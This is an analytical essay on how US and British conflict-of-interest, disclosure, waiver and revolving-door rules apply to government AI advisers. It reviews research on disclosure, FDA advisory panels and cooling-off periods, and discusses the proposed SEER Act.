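Richard Perle helped run a defense investment fund while chairing a Defense Department advisory board, and the Pentagon's inspector general cleared him of misconduct. Much the same rules apply to AI advisers in the US government today. They work fairly well when an official awards a contract to a company he owns, but much less well when he shapes policy for a whole industry.

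### What the criminal ban covers

The main rule is section 208, a criminal law from 1962. The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) bars a federal official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if he knows he has a financial interest in it. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the law applies even to part-time advisers who never sign anything. The interests of his spouse, minor children and general partners also count, as do those of any organization that employs him and any company with which he is negotiating for a job. An official who breaks the law can go to prison for up to one year, or up to five if he did so willfully.

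The ban covers only a "particular matter", which federal regulations define as one focused on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group of them. A license to export one shipment of Nvidia's chips is clearly a particular matter, and a testing rule for the few companies that build frontier models probably is too. A national plan to speed up AI in every industry usually isn't, so an official can work on it regardless of what he owns. In *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, a summary of their bill to tighten the rules, Warren and Stansbury (2025) complain that this let Elon Musk work on matters that affected his own companies. The ban is therefore weakest for broad policy work, which is much of what a president's AI adviser does.

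The ban also applies only if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the official's interests, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016). This makes the ban hard to apply to stakes in venture funds. A fund stake normally counts as an interest in the companies the fund owns. But looser limits on chip exports might raise some start-ups' computing costs and lower others', and a government lawyer could reasonably conclude that the effect is unpredictable. An investor with stakes in hundreds of AI companies might gain from many such decisions without any of them triggering the ban.

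Conflict-of-interest rules cover an expected job only once the official is negotiating with the company or has an arrangement with it. An official who only hopes OpenAI will hire her in two years can work on OpenAI's contracts in the meantime.

A separate regulation normally bars new officials from working on contracts and similar cases involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorizes it. Collin Burns would probably have needed that authorization to oversee CAISI's tests of Anthropic's models. Joe Biden's ethics order made his appointees promise to avoid such cases for two years, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Section 208 doesn't apply to the president.

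### Waivers

An official with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or ask for a waiver. To grant a waiver to most officials, including part-time ones such as David Sacks, the person who appointed them must decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of their work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* lists factors to consider, such as how much discretion the official has, how sensitive the matter is and how much the government needs the official. Someone who runs AI policy for a president has broad discretion over sensitive matters, which counts against a waiver, but the government also has a strong need for that person, which counts in favor.

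Members of advisory committees face an easier test. The appointing official only has to certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. A chip executive with a very large shareholding could pass this test, because the more his company dominates the market, the easier it is to argue that the government needs him.

Under both tests, the person who decides presumably already wanted the adviser. Agencies consult the Office of Government Ethics when they can, but it has no veto. Anyone can ask for a copy of a waiver, though the agency may black out parts of it.

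### Selling the shares

Selling the shares removes the conflict most cleanly, but the tax can be large. An executive who paid $1 million for shares now worth $21 million would owe nearly $4.8 million on the gain at the top federal rate of 23.8%. Congress therefore lets officials who must sell apply for a certificate of divestiture. With the certificate, they can postpone the tax by putting the money into Treasury bonds or diversified funds within 60 days, and they owe it only when they sell those.

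Special government employees can't get these certificates. Congress may have seen no need to give a tax break to people who serve for a few months, but this gives part-time advisers with large holdings the strongest reason to ask for a waiver instead. The certificate also doesn't help someone who can't find a buyer. Shares in private companies can be slow to sell, and a venture fund may tie up its investors' money for ten years.

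### Working 130 days a year

Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that outside experts could help the government without giving up their jobs, according to Public Citizen's *Letter of Support for Special Government Employee Ethics Enforcement & Reform Act* (2025). Warren and Stansbury estimate that there are about 40,000 of these employees. Around 97% sit on advisory committees, which leaves roughly 1,200 others, including seasonal workers and Sacks.

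| Rule | Full-time official | Special government employee | The same, on an advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208 ban | Applies | Applies | Applies, with an extra exemption |
| Test for a waiver | Interest too small to matter | Interest too small to matter | Need outweighs the conflict |
| Outside pay for government work | Normally illegal | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tax-deferred sale | Available | Not available | Not available |
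| Public list of finances | Required in senior posts | Only if senior and serving over 60 days | Rarely required |

The extra exemption lets committee members work on general rules that affect their outside employer along with the rest of its industry. As written, it doesn't cover shares they own and applies only to committee members, although Public Citizen describes special government employees in general as free to do such work.

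The 130-day limit is flexible because it applies to an agency's advance estimate of how long someone will work. An adviser who unexpectedly exceeds an honest estimate doesn't automatically lose his status. The limit also doesn't restrict his influence, and one phone call can matter more than a month of meetings. Some appointees seem to have arranged their terms to avoid disclosure. Warren and Stansbury give the example of Anita Dunn, a Biden adviser whom critics accused of taking an artificially low salary to avoid publishing her finances.

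### Committees and private advisers

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 addresses bias in a group by requiring a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. The committee must also normally announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its papers. EPIC used this law to get public access to the meetings and papers of Eric Schmidt's commission.

The openness rules have worked better than the balance rule. A judge can easily tell whether a committee announced a meeting, but the law has no measure of balance, and courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the balance rule. Trump's science council looks unbalanced in the ordinary sense, since almost all its members are executives and investors. Committees can also do much of their work in subgroups that meet in private. Agencies may appoint some members as "representatives" of an industry,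 and section 208 doesn't apply to them because they aren't government employees.

The law covers only groups, so a president who calls one executive for advice doesn't have to tell anyone. Warren and Stansbury point out that Carl Icahn, a billionaire investor who advised Trump in his first term, never counted as a government employee.

Authors and unofficial diplomats face even fewer rules. Schmidt and Craig Mundie needed no waiver to publish *Genesis*, and no ethics office reviews what Mundie says to Chinese experts or who his clients are. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, but prosecutors have never won a conviction under it. Stricter laws would be hard to justify because people have a right to publish their opinions and talk to foreigners. Publishers and the institutes that host unofficial talks could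 still ask authors and participants for a list of their financial interests and publish it.

### Britain since October 2025

Britain relies more on rules about the jobs people take after leaving office. Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (Acoba) advised former ministers and the most senior officials on whether to accept a job and on what terms. It could recommend a delay or a ban on lobbying, usually for two years, but its advice had no legal force.

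In one of its last cases, Acoba reviewed the advisory roles that Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley Park AI summit as prime minister, took at Anthropic and Microsoft. It did not try to stop him, but it warned that people could reasonably worry about unfair access and influence, and told him not to lobby the government.

The government closed Acoba that month. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over cases involving former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those involving senior officials and political advisers. Ministers who seriously break the rules are now asked to repay their severance money, which is a small penalty for somebody an AI company wants to hire.

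US officials who break the rules on jobs after government can go to prison, but those rules mostly restrict contact with their old agency, so they can usually start a new job at once. British officials can ask someone leaving government to wait before starting a new job, but can do little if the person refuses. Neither system fits Matt Clifford's move very well, because he took the Anthropic job while still chairing a public agency, and his own department decided whether that was acceptable.

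### Does disclosure improve advice?

Disclosure is the most popular remedy, partly because it doesn't require anyone to give anything up. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

According to Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 147 students took part in the experiment as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own guess. They earned more money the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and in half of these cases a note in large type disclosed this to the estimator.

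The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Estimators discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not enough. Cain and colleagues propose that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned their listeners, or may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount the advice.

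Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same thing in a similar game about counting dots. Advisers overstated the number by an average of 92 dots when they had to disclose their conflict of interest and by 29 when they didn't. But in a second experiment, advisers could choose between payment schemes with and without a conflict. 63% chose the conflict when their choice would stay secret, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the advice was less biased on average, and 35% of the people advised got the answer right, compared with 14% without it.

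So disclosure seems to help mainly by leading people to get rid of conflicts. An executive who knows the public will see his Nvidia shares can sell them quickly. An investor whose money is locked in a fund for years is more like the people in the first experiment, whose advice got worse.

In some other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect or faced punishment. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Real advisers often believe what they say, and nobody can prove them wrong. This is true of AI policy, where even disinterested experts disagree about how much testing a model needs.

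All these studies involved small payments and participants whose careers were not at stake. They also tested only what happens between an adviser and the person he advises. Public disclosure also lets reporters and members of Congress read the forms. The New York Times could count Sacks's remaining investments only because he had to disclose them.

### Leaving out people with conflicts

A government could instead exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. The best evidence on this comes from the panels of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs, because their members disclose their ties and vote in public.

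Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 panel meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of members stepped aside. When the researchers recounted the votes without the people who had conflicts, the drug usually received a smaller share, but the majority never changed.

A recount that excludes a member's vote is only partly reassuring, because it can't remove the effect of what that member said before the vote. A persuasive expert may have changed several colleagues' minds. The agency also interprets a close vote differently from a lopsided one.

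Pham-Kanter (2014) examined a larger set of votes, cast by 1,379 panel members from 1997 to 2011, and distinguished between kinds of financial ties. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 50% higher odds of voting in the company's favor. Those who served only on that company's advisory board had about five times the odds. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

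That result suggests that a government choosing between AI suppliers should worry more about an official who owns part of one of them, as Emil Michael did, than about one with small stakes in all of them. The result doesn't apply to industry-wide rules. A drug panel votes on one company's product, so ties to competitors can give a member a reason to vote against it. In a decision on whether to test every frontier model, stakes in five AI companies all give an official the same incentive.

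Exclusion has also proved hard to maintain. Congress capped the FDA's conflict-of-interest waivers for panel members in 2007, and the agency's leaders complained that they struggled to find qualified people. Congress removed the cap in 2012. The FDA still gives industry a non-voting seat on its panels, a compromise that could suit AI committees.

### Do cooling-off periods work?

Senior US officials may not contact their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year after leaving, though they can advise a new employer behind the scenes. The rule applies to most staff only if their basic salary exceeds a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used this threshold to study how officials respond to the rule, with payroll records covering 22 million federal employees.

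In 33 agencies, salaries clustered just below the threshold. The researchers estimate that about half of their staff were responding to the rule, and that they gave up an average of $6,400 to stay below the threshold. Evidence from the SEC supports this explanation, because the agency was exempt until 2013 and its salaries began clustering only after it lost the exemption.

SEC lawyers above the threshold also brought more enforcement actions once the restriction applied to them. This suggests that the prospect of an outside job had made them more lenient, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that SEC lawyers who later joined defense firms had been tougher than average. The new evidence is probably better because it shows how lawyers' behavior changed when outside jobs became less valuable, rather than only comparing those who left with those who stayed.

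Kalmenovitz and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effects of other rules. A two-year restriction would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%. Abolishing the restriction would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These effects are tiny partly because people can easily avoid the rule by turning down a raise, so they are little evidence of what a ban without that loophole would do.

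State laws have a longer record. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, compared electricity prices in states that restricted officials' later jobs with prices in states that didn't. Prices for industrial customers were 5% to 9% lower for four years after a law passed, and then the effect disappeared. Household and commercial prices didn't change significantly. Law and Long think regulators eventually had to let companies pass on rising costs, or that companies found other ways to influence regulators. An AI company that couldn't hire former officials could also seek influence in other ways, such as hiring more lobbyists.

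A narrower law can have clearer effects. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work by Brancaccio and Kang, who found that local government bonds became simpler after states restricted the jobs that the officials issuing them could later take. That fits the regulatory schooling theory about officials who profit from complexity.

The length of the ban matters too. In the study of large listed companies that CLS Blue Sky Blog described, over a third of the officials had started their new jobs within two years of leaving government, so a two-year ban would not have affected the rest.

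This evidence mostly leaves out executives who already have views and investments when they enter government. No cooling-off rule applies to them, and the nearest equivalent is the one-year rule on former employers.

### What strict rules cost

Strict rules can put people off public service. Fisman and colleagues studied state legislatures from 1968 to 2022, a period when many states barred former legislators from lobbying for a year or two. The laws worked as intended, cutting the share of departing legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year from about 6% to about 2%. But the number of new candidates fell by around 15%, and the share of candidates who ran unopposed rose by more than nine percentage points from 31%. Moderates and independents were the most likely to stay away. The researchers suggest that people who seek office for strong ideological reasons care less about what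 they can earn afterward.

If AI advisers respond in the same way, a strict ban might leave a government with fewer pragmatic engineers and more people committed to stopping AI or speeding it up. This is a guess, because advisers, unlike legislators, don't run for election. The evidence on ability is also mixed. Fisman and colleagues found no clear effect on candidates' education, but a study of Italian local politicians, which they cite, found that restrictions raised it.

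The evidence on regulators is less encouraging. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise and left sooner. In their later study, commissioners who couldn't work on their old cases after leaving served about three years less than others, though the sample had only 97 people. Legislators, by contrast, stayed longer. The difference may come from the rules, since a ban on working on old cases rules out more work with every case a commissioner handles, while a one-year wait is the same length whenever she leaves.

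A rule could also depend on what the official did. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, conclude from a model that letting regulators take industry jobs only after certain kinds of report is usually more efficient than banning all such moves. For example, a tester who had reported serious faults in a company's model might be free to join the company, while one who had approved the model would have to wait. Testers could invent faults to qualify for a job, so someone would have to check their work.

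### Experts with less to gain

Governments would need fewer waivers if they had more experts of their own. Congress has very few. In October, Irwin (2026) reported in the publication Transformer that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first.

Higher pay would help agencies such as CAISI keep their testers. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. But a raise could push a tester over the salary threshold for the cooling-off rule, which would make it harder for her to leave. A large raise may make up for that, but a small one could make the job less attractive.

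In theory, advisers with opposed interests can correct each other if both can see the evidence. The balance requirement for advisory committees could bring such advisers together at little cost. A committee on frontier AI might include a bank that has to defend itself against hacking by new models, or an insurer that would pay for the damage. Both would know a good deal about the risks and would lose money if the rules were too lax.

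The newest source of expertise is outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

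Letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies could greatly help officials who can't check what companies tell them. An evaluator who has read a company's internal test results can contradict a misleading summary of them, and an official who reads the evaluator's report has less need of a former executive to interpret the company's claims. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. But examiners have a legal right to be there, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could presumably end the agreements. Evaluators may also hope for jobs at the companies they study, or become friends with the staff. A law could have a public agency choose the evaluators and guarantee their access, but these personal ties and job hopes would remain a problem, as they are for bank examiners.

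Evaluators can't replace every kind of adviser. They can report that a model helps people find software flaws, but an official still has to decide whether that justifies delaying the model's release.

### Proposals for reform

The most detailed US proposal is Warren and Stansbury's SEER Act, introduced in April 2025. It would apply the ordinary ethics rules to special government employees from their 61st day of work, except the rules on outside pay, which would apply after the 130th. For everyone except ordinary members of advisory committees, the Office of Government Ethics would have to approve any waiver, and the public could read waivers and most financial disclosures without having to request them. A public database would show how many days each adviser outside those committees had worked.

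Two of its provisions address important gaps for AI. Special government employees, except ordinary committee members, would have to resolve conflicts involving their outside employers even when the work was part of a broad policy, if that part would count as a particular matter by itself. The chairs of advisory committees would face the stricter test for waivers, which would have made it harder to justify a chair with investments like Schmidt's.

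If the bill had been law in 2025, Sacks could have kept his job at Craft Ventures for a while, but he would have needed an outside office to approve his waivers, and nobody would have had to guess how many days he had worked. The bill would not have affected his phone call to Trump in May 2026, because he had left his White House job by then. It also doesn't cover officials who hope for a job they haven't begun to negotiate.

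Public Citizen supports the bill. Its *Musk Just One of Many "Special Government Employees" in High-Level Roles* (2025) reports that the administration had put at least a dozen people besides Musk into influential posts on these terms. But the Senate bill went to a committee the day Warren introduced it, and all its cosponsors were Democrats (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill tracker PolicySoup still listed it at the committee stage in 2026 (*SEER Act 2025*, 2025). Unless Congress passes it within weeks, it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

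Ethics rules have advanced further where a bill needed Democratic votes. According to *Trump agrees to new bipartisan ethics provision in massive crypto bill* (Kim, 2026), Trump accepted in September 2026 much of an ethics proposal attached to a large cryptocurrency bill. The revised text would require divestment or a blind trust for any "significant" stake in a company that issues cryptocurrency. A similar rule for AI would be simple to write, but a blind trust wouldn't help much with venture investments, because the owner knows what he put into the trust and the trustee may be unable to sell it.

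Enforcement may need reform more than the rules do. The Justice Department prosecutes violations of section 208, and its leaders work for the same president who appoints the advisers. POGO argues that the Trump administration has also weakened the bodies that would investigate, including the Office of Government Ethics and the inspectors general, many of whom Trump fired in January 2025. The cryptocurrency bill addressed this by giving state attorneys general a part in enforcement. White House officials objected privately that Democratic attorneys general could use this power against Trump and Republican ones could use it against elected Democrats.
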